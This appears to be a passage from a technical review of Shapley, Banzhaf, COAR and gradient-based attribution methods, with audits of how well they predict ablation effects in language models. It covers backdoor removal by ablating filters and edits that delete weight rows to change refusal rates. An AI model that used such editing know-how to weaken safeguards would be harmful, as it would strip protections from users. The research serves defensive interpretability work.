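Single lesions were also enough to show the paradox that the neuron could be deleted safely but its self-loop could not. The neuron must therefore have had another connection that the self-loop counteracted. It had 11 connections, so one could have found the one responsible by removing the self-loop together with each of the other ten in turn. The Shapley values made that search unnecessary because the exciting input had a large negative score, even though removing that input alone had no visible effect.

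## What do the approximations change?

An estimated score can be wrong in two ways. It can be noisy because it comes from a sample of coalitions, and this error shrinks as the sample grows. The method can also estimate something other than the score it is named after, and a larger sample does not correct that error.

One component's Shapley or Banzhaf value is an average of 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, each the difference between two values of v. These differences use every coalition once, so the calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v. The same evaluations also give every other component's score. If v can be any function, an exact method must evaluate every coalition, because changing v for any one coalition would change the scores.

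*Going with the Flow* (Kempinski and Kachman, 2025) puts the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 players, which form 1,048,576 coalitions. The players in the paper control the links of a flow network, but 20 attention heads form the same number of coalitions. The paper also notes that computing either the Shapley or the Banzhaf value is #P-hard in general, so an efficient exact algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

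### Sampling orders

The standard estimate of a Shapley value averages contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all n! of them. As *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) points out, one order gives a contribution for every component from n + 1 evaluations, because the value after one step is also the starting value for the next. For the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, that is 145 evaluations. The average is unbiased and its error falls as 1/√T with T orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

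Suppose a large model has three redundant heads, any one of which is enough for refusal. If heads are switched on in a random order, each of the three adds 1 when it comes before the other two, which happens in a third of orders. The standard error of its estimated Shapley score is about 0.047 after 100 sampled orders and 0.005 after 10,000. This error is all sampling noise, and the estimate converges to the exact value, 1/3.

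Banzhaf estimates can reuse each evaluation for every component's score. The method draws each coalition S by coin flips, adds 2v(S) to the running total of each component that is on, and subtracts 2v(S) for each that is off. It then divides the totals by the number of coalitions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) explains that this reuse has a drawback because the noise depends on the size of v, not on the differences that components make. If a model refuses every prompt whichever heads are on, every true score is zero. Measuring v with and without a head shows this immediately, but the reuse method still has a standard error of 0.02 after 10,000 coalitions.

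### Skipping coalitions

Truncation saves computation by measuring only part of each removal order. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang removed heads in random order and stopped when fewer than half were left. They did this to weight the scores towards networks that are mostly intact, but it changes what the scores measure.

The Shapley value is the area from 0 to 1 under the curve m(t), a component's expected contribution when each other component is on with probability t. In a large model, skipping coalitions with fewer than half the heads on leaves only the area from 1/2 to 1. For one of three redundant heads, m(t) is (1 − t)², so that area is

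$$\int_{1/2}^{1}(1-t)^2\,dt = \frac{1}{24}$$

This is the head's score if the skipped contributions count as zero. If the average leaves them out, the score is twice as large, or 1/12. Held and Yang don't say which they did. Leaving them out doubles every head's expected score, so the choice doesn't affect the signs or the ranking, but it matters to anyone who compares the scores with a fixed threshold.

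The table compares the three redundant heads with three heads that are all necessary for refusal.

| Coalitions used | Any one of three suffices | The model needs all three |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes equally (Shapley) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Each other head on with probability 1/2 (Banzhaf) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| At least half the heads on, skipped terms count as zero | 0.042 | 0.292 |
| At least half the heads on, skipped terms left out | 0.083 | 0.583 |
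| 80% of heads ablated at random | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10% of heads ablated at random | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All other heads on (single ablation) | 0 | 1 |

More sampling wouldn't make the numbers in a column agree, because each is already the exact value of a different quantity. Skipping the small coalitions has the advantage of distinguishing the two models, which the Shapley and Banzhaf values can't do, and it moves the scores towards the effect of deleting one head. However, it also makes redundant heads harder to notice.

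Truncation also changes the scores' total. With skipped terms counted as zero, the three redundant heads' scores add up to 1/8, which is the chance that switching off a random half of the model's heads disables all three. The scores therefore divide up the damage from losing half the heads rather than all of them.

Ghorbani and Zou truncated by performance instead of size. They removed filters from the full network in random order until accuracy fell below a threshold, then counted the remaining contributions as zero. For Inception-v3, they give the threshold as 20% in one appendix and 10% in another. Removing about 10% of the filters at random broke the network, so more than 90% of the contributions in each order were never measured. SqueezeNet broke after losing about a fifth of its filters.

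Skipping these contributions would hardly change the Shapley value if a broken network stays broken as more filters are removed, because the contributions would be close to zero. The exact value would then come almost entirely from networks with at least nine-tenths of their filters on, which may help explain why deleting the top-scoring filters did so much damage. But the assumption needs checking for each value function. If v is the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't answer, a model that produces only gibberish gets a perfect result, so v needn't fall as heads are removed.

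Ghorbani and Zou's earlier paper, *Data Shapley* (2019), scores training examples and truncates at the other end. It adds examples one at a time, starting from none, and stops once performance is within a chosen tolerance of performance on the full set. Applied to components, this rule could skip contributions to the nearly intact network, which matter most for predicting the effect of a deletion.

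*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) states that the threshold bounds the resulting bias. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026), which scores parts of the skills that AI agents use, makes the weaker claim that the threshold bounds the sum of the skipped contributions, though individual contributions can exceed it and cancel each other.

In general, only the weaker claim is correct, as the earlier example with heads D and L shows. That model refuses every prompt with both heads off and with both on. The rule would therefore stop before switching on anything and give both heads a score of zero, however small the tolerance, although their exact scores are −0.25 and 0.25. If no component ever lowers v, contributions cannot cancel, and the threshold bounds the bias of each score.

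*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* uses "truncated" for a different shortcut, which keeps the dividends of single heads and pairs and drops those of larger groups. In the refusal game, each of three redundant heads would get 1 from its own dividend and −1/2 from each of its two pairs, for a score of 0. The dropped dividend of the group of three would have raised each score to the correct 1/3. With four redundant heads, each would score −1/2, even though no head ever reduces refusals.

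### Searching for the top scorers

Finding the 100 most important filters doesn't require precise scores for the other 17,000. Ghorbani and Zou treat the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score. After each order, it continues sampling only the filters whose interval contains the current 100th-highest score, and it stops when none are left.

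The intervals come from a formula called the empirical Bernstein bound. If a filter has t sampled contributions with average φ̂ and variance σ̂², then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$|\phi-\hat\phi| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(t-1)}$$

R is the range of possible contributions, here set to 1. The first term is small for a filter whose contributions hardly vary, so such filters drop out of the search early.

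On SqueezeNet, ordinary sampling took about 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit search needed 8.7% as many on average, and fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.988, so the search added little noise to the ranking. This comparison may not test the effect of truncation, because the paper doesn't say whether the slower estimate also skipped contributions. If it did, both sets of scores would share the same bias and could agree almost perfectly despite it.

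The search saves time by leaving scores far from the cut-off imprecise. A low score shows that a filter isn't in the top 100, but it may not be accurate enough to justify pruning that filter. Held and Yang moved the cut-off to zero. They stopped sampling a head once its interval was entirely above zero, which meant the head probably wasn't harmful, and later pruned the heads whose intervals were entirely below zero.

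Held and Yang describe each end of an interval as having 95% confidence. If that were exact and every head's true score were zero, one would expect about seven of the 144 heads to look harmful by chance. They pruned four to nine heads per language on the inference task. However, Ghorbani and Zou found these bounds pessimistic in practice, and Held and Yang got the same set of harmful heads in three separate runs.

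### Fitting a sum to random coalitions

Another family of methods uses regression. KernelSHAP, the best known, approximates v(S) by v(∅) plus one number for each component in S. It chooses the numbers by weighted least squares and requires them to add up to v(N) − v(∅). A coalition of size s gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

KernelSHAP's fit gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every coalition. In practice it uses only a sample of them, which biases the estimates slightly. The bias disappears as the sample grows, so the target is still the Shapley value.

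*Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar regression for Banzhaf values. It codes each component as +1/2 when on and −1/2 when off, and fits v(S) by ordinary least squares, weighting every coalition equally. Because the components' codes are uncorrelated across all coalitions, each coefficient is the average of v with that component on minus the average with it off, which is its Banzhaf value.

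Their algorithm fits a random sample of coalitions, each paired with its complement, the coalition of all the other components. They tested it on eight datasets with a model's inputs as players, using 20 evaluations per player. The median squared error, relative to the size of the scores, was at most 0.0012. Sampling contributions separately gave medians between 0.0019 and 0.0173.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to n log n is enough to guarantee, with high probability,

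$$\|\hat\phi-\phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2$$

where ε shrinks as the sample grows, and γ is the squared size of the part of v that the fit misses, divided by that of the part it captures. If refusal needs ten particular heads, γ is about 101, so the guarantee is about a hundred times weaker than when the fit captures half of v. The error bound is least useful for safeguards whose parts depend strongly on each other.

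### COAR: scoring a nearly intact network

COAR, which Shah and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a regression to coalitions much closer to the full network. For one input, it sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of components to zero, measures the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It then fits a linear function with one coefficient per component.

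The result of such a regression depends on how the coalitions are drawn. Let xᵢ be 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is off, and suppose each component is on independently with probability p. The least-squares coefficient of i is then

$$w_i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, v)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)} = \mathbb{E}[v \mid i \text{ on}] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid i \text{ off}] = m_i(p)$$

The first step works because the components are independent, so the others don't affect i's coefficient. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) proves a more general version that also covers groups. COAR's coefficients therefore approximate Banzhaf values with a keep probability of 0.95 or 0.9 instead of 0.5.

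COAR's coefficients only approximate weighted Banzhaf values, partly because COAR ablates exactly 5% or 10% of the components each time. Since the number of components left on never varies, adding the same constant to every coefficient and adjusting the intercept would not change the fit. The data therefore determine the differences between coefficients, which closely match the differences between weighted Banzhaf values, but not the sign of a coefficient close to zero. Noise adds further error. For a ResNet-50 image classifier with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues used 100,000 ablations per image, fewer than five per coefficient.

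To test the coefficients, they ablated new random sets of 1,136 filters, 5% of those in ResNet-50. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins. The best of four alternative methods, adding up single-ablation effects, reached 0.34. In ResNet-18, a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, COAR's correlation was 0.74 when the test ablated 10% of filters, the same share used to fit the coefficients. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

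This is strong evidence that a score better predicts the effect of a deletion when it is computed from deletions of similar size. It doesn't show that single ablation is a worse score in general, since single ablation is exact by definition when only one filter is deleted. The decline is gentle, but the published figures cover only a narrow range and provide little evidence about deleting half the network.

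Shah and colleagues then used the coefficients to edit networks. They calculated each component's coefficients for a few target images and a few reference images, and used a t-test to compare its average coefficients on the two sets. They ablated the components with the most extreme results, without retraining the network. The table gives accuracy on the target images.

| Network and target | Components ablated | Before | After |
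|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images with a backdoor trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| CLIP, objects with misleading text added | 300 | 54% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, hair colour, worst-classified group | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, land and water birds, worst-classified group | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| ResNet-50, chain-link fences, to be forgotten | 8 | 66% | 20% |

In the backdoor experiment, half the training images of airplanes contained a blue square. The defenders used ten pairs of images, each pair showing the same image with and without the square. After their edit, accuracy on clean images was within one percentage point of the original 89%, and accuracy on triggered images was five points below it. In the text experiment, the scores came from images with words added by computer, but the edit also worked on the photographs of real attacks reported in the table. The hair-colour edit reduced overall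 test accuracy by 5%.

These results come from actual deletions, so they support the edits even if the coefficients are inaccurate. But the backdoor defenders already knew the trigger, and COAR could miss a more redundant backdoor. If any one of three filters were enough to carry the backdoor, each would get only about 1% of the credit at a keep probability of 0.9, and deleting the highest-scoring filters might leave all three in place.

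Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beats the alternatives with two to five times fewer samples. In preliminary tests, it also produced predictive scores for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

### A keep probability for pruning

The biased Banzhaf index of Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues is the same kind of score, computed with most of the network off. Their procedure for choosing the keep probability, the chance that each unit stays on, gave 0.175 and 0.225 for two small networks that classify handwritten digits. At a keep probability of 0.2, each of three redundant heads would score 0.64, and each of three jointly necessary heads would score 0.04.

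The best keep probability depended on the pruning method. When the neurons of the second network were scored once and pruned all together, the biased index did best and the plain Banzhaf value did worse. When a few neurons were pruned at a time and the scores were recomputed after each round, the biased index did significantly worse than both the plain Banzhaf and Shapley values. One possible reason is that each small round removes neurons from a mostly intact network, while a low keep probability scores neurons with most of the others removed.

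Recomputing the scores also mattered more than refining them. With about a fifth of the neurons left, pruning in rounds and recomputing the scores after each round gave an accuracy of 0.871, compared with 0.585 for pruning in one step. Building the network up from nothing in rounds, with the scores recomputed in the same way, gave 0.916.

On AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, deleting the smallest weights worked slightly better than using any of these scores. Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues suspect that noise is part of the reason. The network was too large for them to score all its neurons together, so they scored each layer separately with the other layers fully on. This also changes the quantity being estimated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of the choice of game.

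### Following gradients

Gradient methods replace on-off experiments with calculus. Integrated gradients moves every component's output gradually from its replacement value r to its actual value a. If F is the measured behaviour as a function of these outputs, component i's score is

$$(a_i-r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\bigl(r+t(a-r)\bigr)\,dt$$

Integrated gradients resembles the Shapley value, which is the area under m(t), and the two are equal if F is Owen's multilinear extension. In a real network they usually differ, because the Shapley value averages over states in which each component is fully on or fully off, whereas integrated gradients uses states in which every component is partly on.

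Suppose head A adds 2 to a refusal signal, head B adds 1, and the model's refusal score is their sum, capped at 1. Either head alone reaches the cap, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Integrated gradients scales both contributions by t as t rises from 0 to 1. The sum is then 3t, which reaches the cap at t = 1/3, and further increases have no effect. The method therefore assigns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 to A and 1/3 to B. It ranks A above B, although the two heads are interchangeable under deletion.

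Computers approximate the integral by summing gradients at a limited number of points. Using more points reduces the numerical error, but the result still approaches 2/3, not 1/2. If v is a yes-or-no result, such as whether the model refuses, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so researchers have to choose a smoother measure first.

Neuron conductance is further from ablation. It gradually changes the input image from a baseline to the real image, and adds up the part of the output's change that passes through a given neuron. If y is the neuron's output, its conductance is

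$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{dt}\,dt$$

Conductance never switches the neuron off, and all the other neurons change along with it. Shah and colleagues found that conductance correlated weakly with the effects of ablation in all three of their image classifiers. So did internal influence, which applies integrated gradients to a layer's output as if it were the network's input.

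Gradient methods don't always save much time. Ghorbani and Zou approximated the conductance integral with 50 steps, which took 19 hours on a cluster of 100 machines, compared with 21 hours for Neuron Shapley.

### Newer estimators and error bounds

Research since 2025 has greatly reduced the noise. Witter and colleagues first fit a simpler function f to v, such as a set of decision trees, whose scores they can compute exactly. They then estimate only the remainder by sampling, using

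$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

If f is close to v, the remainder is small, and so is the noise in its estimate. Fitting f and estimating the remainder on separate samples keeps the result unbiased. On eight datasets with inputs as players, the error was up to 11 times lower than with order sampling and 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP. But the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP when there were few samples.

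Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, prove that the number of evaluations needed for a given error in the whole set of scores grows only in proportion to n. For a simple method that reuses every coalition, they show that, if v is between −1 and 1 and the keep probability is p, the following number of evaluations is enough:

$$\frac{4n}{\epsilon^2\,\min(p,\,1-p)^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With 144 heads, an error ε of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, this is in the worst case about 850,000 evaluations for the Banzhaf value and 85 million for a keep probability of 0.95. At 0.95, each head is off in only one coalition in 20, so there is little data on the network without it. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice.

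The bound applies to the length of the whole error vector, so an estimate can satisfy it even when small scores are seriously wrong. If ten heads are jointly necessary and each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, estimating all ten as zero gives an error vector whose length is only 0.006, well within the limit of 0.1.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose each new pair of coalitions. A statistical model of v predicts which coalition and complement would most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Earlier versions took so long to choose coalitions that they were practical only when evaluating v was very slow. The new version cuts this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. On average, it beats methods with a fixed sampling plan when an evaluation takes at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations are enough. A few thousand evaluations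 is less than one per filter in Inception-v3.

Part of the speed comes from fitting only what Rundel and colleagues call the odd component of v:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr]$$

Some approximations fit only v_odd, the odd part of v, because the rest cancels out of every Shapley value. But the rest is what distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity. For two heads, v_odd is −1/2 with both off, 1/2 with both on and 0 with only one on, whether either head is enough or the model needs both. An auditor who uses such a method should therefore keep the original measurements of v, which still distinguish the two cases.

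### Rare coalitions and rare prompts

Components that matter only occasionally are the hardest to score. Suppose a head's contribution is 1 in a fraction q of sampled coalitions and 0 in the rest. With T samples, the standard error relative to the true score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{qT}}$$

so an error of 10% takes about 100/q samples when q is small. For one of ten jointly necessary heads, the Banzhaf value requires about 51,000 samples. With only 1,000, there is a 14% chance that the head never makes a difference and gets an estimate of exactly zero. The Shapley value of 1/10 needs about 900 orders, because it gives more weight to coalitions with nearly everything on. Single ablation detects the head with two measurements.

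The bandit search has some protection against this mistake. If every sampled contribution is zero, the first term of the Bernstein bound vanishes but the second doesn't. With δ at 0.1, the interval still extends 0.0007 on either side of zero after 10,000 samples. A long run of zeros can therefore show that a score is small, but not that the component never matters.

Rare prompts cause a different problem, which sampling more coalitions can't solve. Held and Yang used 512 prompts. If a head matters on only one prompt in 10,000, a random set of that size has about a 95% chance of containing none of the relevant prompts. In that case, even an exact calculation over all 2ⁿ coalitions would give the head a score of zero.

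The two kinds of rarity multiply, so a head that matters in one coalition in 512 and on one prompt in 1,000 makes a difference in about one in 512,000 combinations of coalition and prompt. If someone already suspects which prompts matter, the best remedy is to measure v on those prompts, as the backdoor defenders did with triggered images.

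## What happened when scores were tested against interventions in language models?

Two audits from 2026 compared component scores in language models with the measured effects of changing the same components. In the first, SHAP scores were weakly related to the size of those effects and not reliably related to their direction. In the second, some rankings were almost perfectly reproducible, yet vital parts of a model appeared dispensable in them. Both audits matter for safety because people often accept a stable ranking, or agreement between methods, instead of testing with an intervention.

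### SHAP scores for features of GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of directions, called features. It has many features, but only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 32,768 features and rewrote the activations at layer 7 of GPT-2 small.

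They trained two probes to tell from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. A linear probe got 76.1% of sentences right, and a small neural network got 73.5%. They then calculated SHAP values for the features in each probe. For the linear probe these are exact Shapley values, and feature j's score on sentence x is

$$\phi_j(x) = w_j\,(x_j - \mu_j)$$

where w_j is the probe's weight for the feature, x_j is the feature's activation at the last token, and μ_j is its average over 100 background sentences.

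Each intervention changed one feature inside GPT-2, either setting it to zero or raising it by a chosen amount, a form of steering. The outcome measured was the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" as the next word. The main test steered 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of sentences. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

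| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small network | Gradient at the actual input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Only the correlations above 0.25 are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. At a correlation of 0.28, the SHAP ranking accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect, so it is a poor basis for choosing which features to change.

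The failure on direction is worse for safety work, because someone who wants to suppress a harmful tendency has to know which way a feature pushes. But the way the scores were averaged could explain this failure by itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, which for the linear probe gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

x̄_j is the feature's average over the 2,000 sentences. Those sentences and the 100 background sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so x̄_j and μ_j differ only by chance, and the sign of Φ_j is nearly random. The weight w_j alone predicted direction fairly well, at 0.410, but multiplying it by a random sign removed that information.

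The small network has the same problem. SHAP compares a sentence with background sentences, and swapping the two reverses the sign of every score. The scores therefore average about zero when the sentences and the background sentences come from the same source.

Scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested them by ablating features in 100 sentences. For the linear probe, single-sentence scores had a correlation of 0.414 with effect size, compared with −0.269 for averaged scores. Much of this gap came from features that were inactive in the sentence, where ablation has no effect. Among active features only, the correlations were 0.202 for single-sentence scores and 0.285 for averaged scores.

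The single-sentence scores still did better than the averaged scores on direction, at 0.144 against −0.311. Xie and Al-Moubayed treat this as one of their two robust findings, but 0.144 is very low. The comparison also used the same averaged scores for all 100 sentences, so one unlucky set of random signs would count against the averaged scores on every sentence.

### The probe and the model are different games

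SHAP scored features by their contribution to the probe's answer, while the interventions tested their effect on GPT-2's next word. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch deliberately, because people often use explanations of a probe to draw conclusions about the model being probed. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from comparing effects on two different outputs.

In the linear probe, the features' contributions add together, so each feature's Shapley value, Banzhaf value and single-ablation effect are the same. Averaging over coalitions therefore explains none of the gap. The audit is good evidence against reading a probe's scores as effects on the model, but it provides little evidence about Shapley values calculated on GPT-2's own output.

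D'Souza's attempt to remove stereotypes had the same mismatch. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also computes attention heads' SHAP values on a separate classifier that predicts whether a model's answers are correct.

Scores from a classifier can still locate important heads. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, zeroing the heads with the most extreme SHAP values eventually made the code model get every previously correct prediction wrong. On one task, the smallest model, with 720 heads, reached that point after losing the 200 heads with the most positive scores or the 100 with the most negative. Zeroing random heads, or heads with scores near zero, caused a more gradual decline. As in GPT-2, the size of a score was more informative than its sign.

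### Sentences with a word added or removed

In ordinary text nobody knows in advance which features matter, so a low correlation could also mean that the test is too noisy to detect a good score. To check this, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences by deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence, and another 100 by adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. So the measurement works, but it is noisy enough to lower the correlation of even a perfect score.

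They then tested whether the scores could separate the features whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP reached 0.792 for added sentiment but only 0.520 for deleted sentiment. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

A simpler possible explanation is that the features that responded to the word are inactive after it is deleted. In the linear probe, an inactive feature's score is −w_jμ_j, which is small if the feature is rarely active. Ablating it in the edited sentence also has no effect, because it is already off.

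The success with added words is weaker evidence for SHAP scores than it appears. Scores averaged over all sentences and scores for the edited sentence both reached 0.792, although the averages contain no information about the particular edit. The added clause also came at the end of the sentence, where the features were measured, while a deleted word could be anywhere. SHAP scores may therefore have done well by favoring features that often change near the end of a sentence, regardless of the edit.

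For safety, the failure on deletions matters more. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request because a feature that normally signals danger didn't activate. The feature's absence is the cause, but on that prompt the feature is likely to have a low score, and ablating it has no effect. To find the cause, an auditor would have to switch the feature on or compare the prompt with one where it activates.

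### How much the choice of features matters

The results also depended heavily on which features were compared. The table shows the correlation between SHAP scores and effect size in versions of the test that steered features at every token, whereas the main results above came from steering at the last token only.

| Features tested | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random features, first draw | −0.08 | −0.30 |
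| 20 random features, average of ten draws | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The 20 highest scores, ignoring sign | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| The 20 highest positive scores | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| All 116 features | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Someone who tested only 20 features could have reported anything from a negative correlation to a strong positive one. When Xie and Al-Moubayed corrected for all 150 tests across the ten draws, none remained statistically significant. The results for all 116 features are more trustworthy, but they come from one layer of one small model on one task, so they don't establish how well SHAP would do on features related to refusal or deception in a current model.

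### Stable rankings that mark vital rows as dispensable

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings of weight-matrix rows by deleting a large share of the rows in five language models, which had between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Deleting a row means setting its weights to zero. Each row computes one number in a layer's output, and Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.4 million rows.

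They compared seven ways of ranking rows, which they call selectors. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use gradients or something similar. LRP starts from the model's output and divides it among the parts of each earlier layer in turn. A third selector averages these two rankings. The other four rank rows by the average size of their output, by the size of their weights, by weights multiplied by the size of their inputs (a method called Wanda), or at random.

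A good selector should rank rows lowest only if the model can do without them. Eswar and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked 30% of rows from Llama 3.1 8B and measured perplexity, which is 10.6 for the intact model. They also compared each method's ranking from 8 text samples with its ranking from 128.

| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
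|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 1, because it uses no text | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP and integrated gradients averaged | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 |
| Random | not applicable | 762,286 | 645,432 |

The three most stable rankings were useless for finding rows to delete. A perplexity of 139,874 is worse than guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Wanda's perplexity rose from about 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128. Its ranking is stable because it depends mostly on the weights, which don't change with the text.

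Integrated gradients was both more stable than LRP and better at finding dispensable rows, so instability isn't an advantage. Large deletions were still harmful, even with the better selectors. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% by LRP reduced average accuracy on eight standard tasks from 67.1% to 32.5%, about as low as removing 10% at random. With integrated gradients, accuracy fell to 58.4%.

The ranking of the selectors can also change with the model and the amount deleted. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the lowest 10% by mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while doing so by integrated gradients raised it to 57.1. But removing the lowest 30% by mean activation destroyed the model, so the result of the small deletion did not predict the effect of the larger one.

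The audit didn't include SHAP or sampled Shapley values. Mean activation involves no ablation, so its failure isn't evidence against them, and the results for integrated gradients don't apply to them directly. The point about stability still applies, because an exact Shapley value is perfectly reproducible yet can be the same for a redundant head as for an essential one. A repeatable ranking shows that sampling noise is low, but the score may still not measure the effect of a deletion.

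### Deleting rows to make a model refuse

In a second set of experiments, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four models refuse more harmful requests by deleting rows that promote compliance. Their value function was the difference between the logits of words that begin refusals, such as "Unfortunately", and words that begin compliant answers, such as "Sure". For each of five topics, they used 64 pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless. A row scored highly if it pushed towards compliance more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones, but its score was reduced if it also mattered for ordinary text.

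They tried many combinations of penalty and number of deletions, and reported the one that made the model refuse the most harmful prompts while refusing at most 10% of the matching harmless prompts and keeping its perplexity below 100. Choosing the best of so many settings makes the reported rates somewhat optimistic.

To test whether it matters which rows are deleted within a layer, Eswar and colleagues deleted as many random rows from each layer as LRP had selected there. They did this three times for each topic. The table gives the percentage of 500 harmful prompts that Llama 3.1 8B refused after each deletion.

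| Topic | Share of rows deleted by LRP | LRP | Random rows in the same layers, average | Integrated gradients | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4 | 27.4 | 84.4 | 12.4 |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6 | 26.4 | 83.8 | 8.0 |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8 | 4.3 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8 | 0.3 | 57.6 | 2.6 |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0 | 0.5 | 54.0 | 3.6 |

The control is convincing on its main point, because deleting LRP's rows produced 46 to 77 percentage points more refusals than deleting random rows in the same layers. However, this comparison covers only LRP on one model, and it overstates the edit's effect because the random deletions lowered refusals. The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts. Deleting LRP's rows raised that by about 33 points, and deleting random rows lowered it by about 21.

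Using mean activation also lowered refusals, from 48.8% to 12.4% on hate prompts. Someone who trusted this score because it was stable, and used it to try to strengthen refusals, would have eliminated most of them.

The medical and legal results for LRP come from badly damaged models. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 51% to zero, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 68% to about 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Eswar and colleagues attribute the damage to the number of deletions these topics require, rather than to the method that selected the rows. But integrated gradients required deleting only 1% of the rows for either topic and did far less damage to general knowledge.

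Even the better edits had substantial side effects. For hate and crime, the edits made with gradient-based selectors lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by 22 to 34 points. The edited models also refused 66% to 88% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, up from about 30% before editing. They rarely refused the matching harmless prompts, so how precise the edit looks depends on which harmless prompts one tests.

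Eswar and colleagues tested the edited models on harmful questions from another benchmark, SorryBench, to check that the models had learned more than refusal-like openings. The model refused 86% of the crime questions after deletion of rows chosen by LRP, 76% with rows chosen by integrated gradients and 84% with rows chosen at random. This test therefore provides little evidence that either method found rows specific to refusing crime requests. An auditor needs the random control on every test, including those meant to show that a result generalises.

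### Agreement and disagreement between methods

Several methods can produce similar rankings without those rankings being right about the model. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's small network, SHAP, integrated gradients and the simple gradient method ranked features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. But all three were computed on the same probe, so their rankings could agree and still be wrong about GPT-2. For the linear probe, the three formulas are mathematically identical, so the rankings agree perfectly, but their correlation with the size of the intervention effects is 0.256.

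In the row-deletion tests, the three selectors that failed produced more similar rankings than the two that succeeded, so a majority vote among the five would have favoured the three that failed. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rankings by weight size, Wanda and mean activation had pairwise correlations of 0.71 to 0.88, compared with 0.65 between LRP and integrated gradients.

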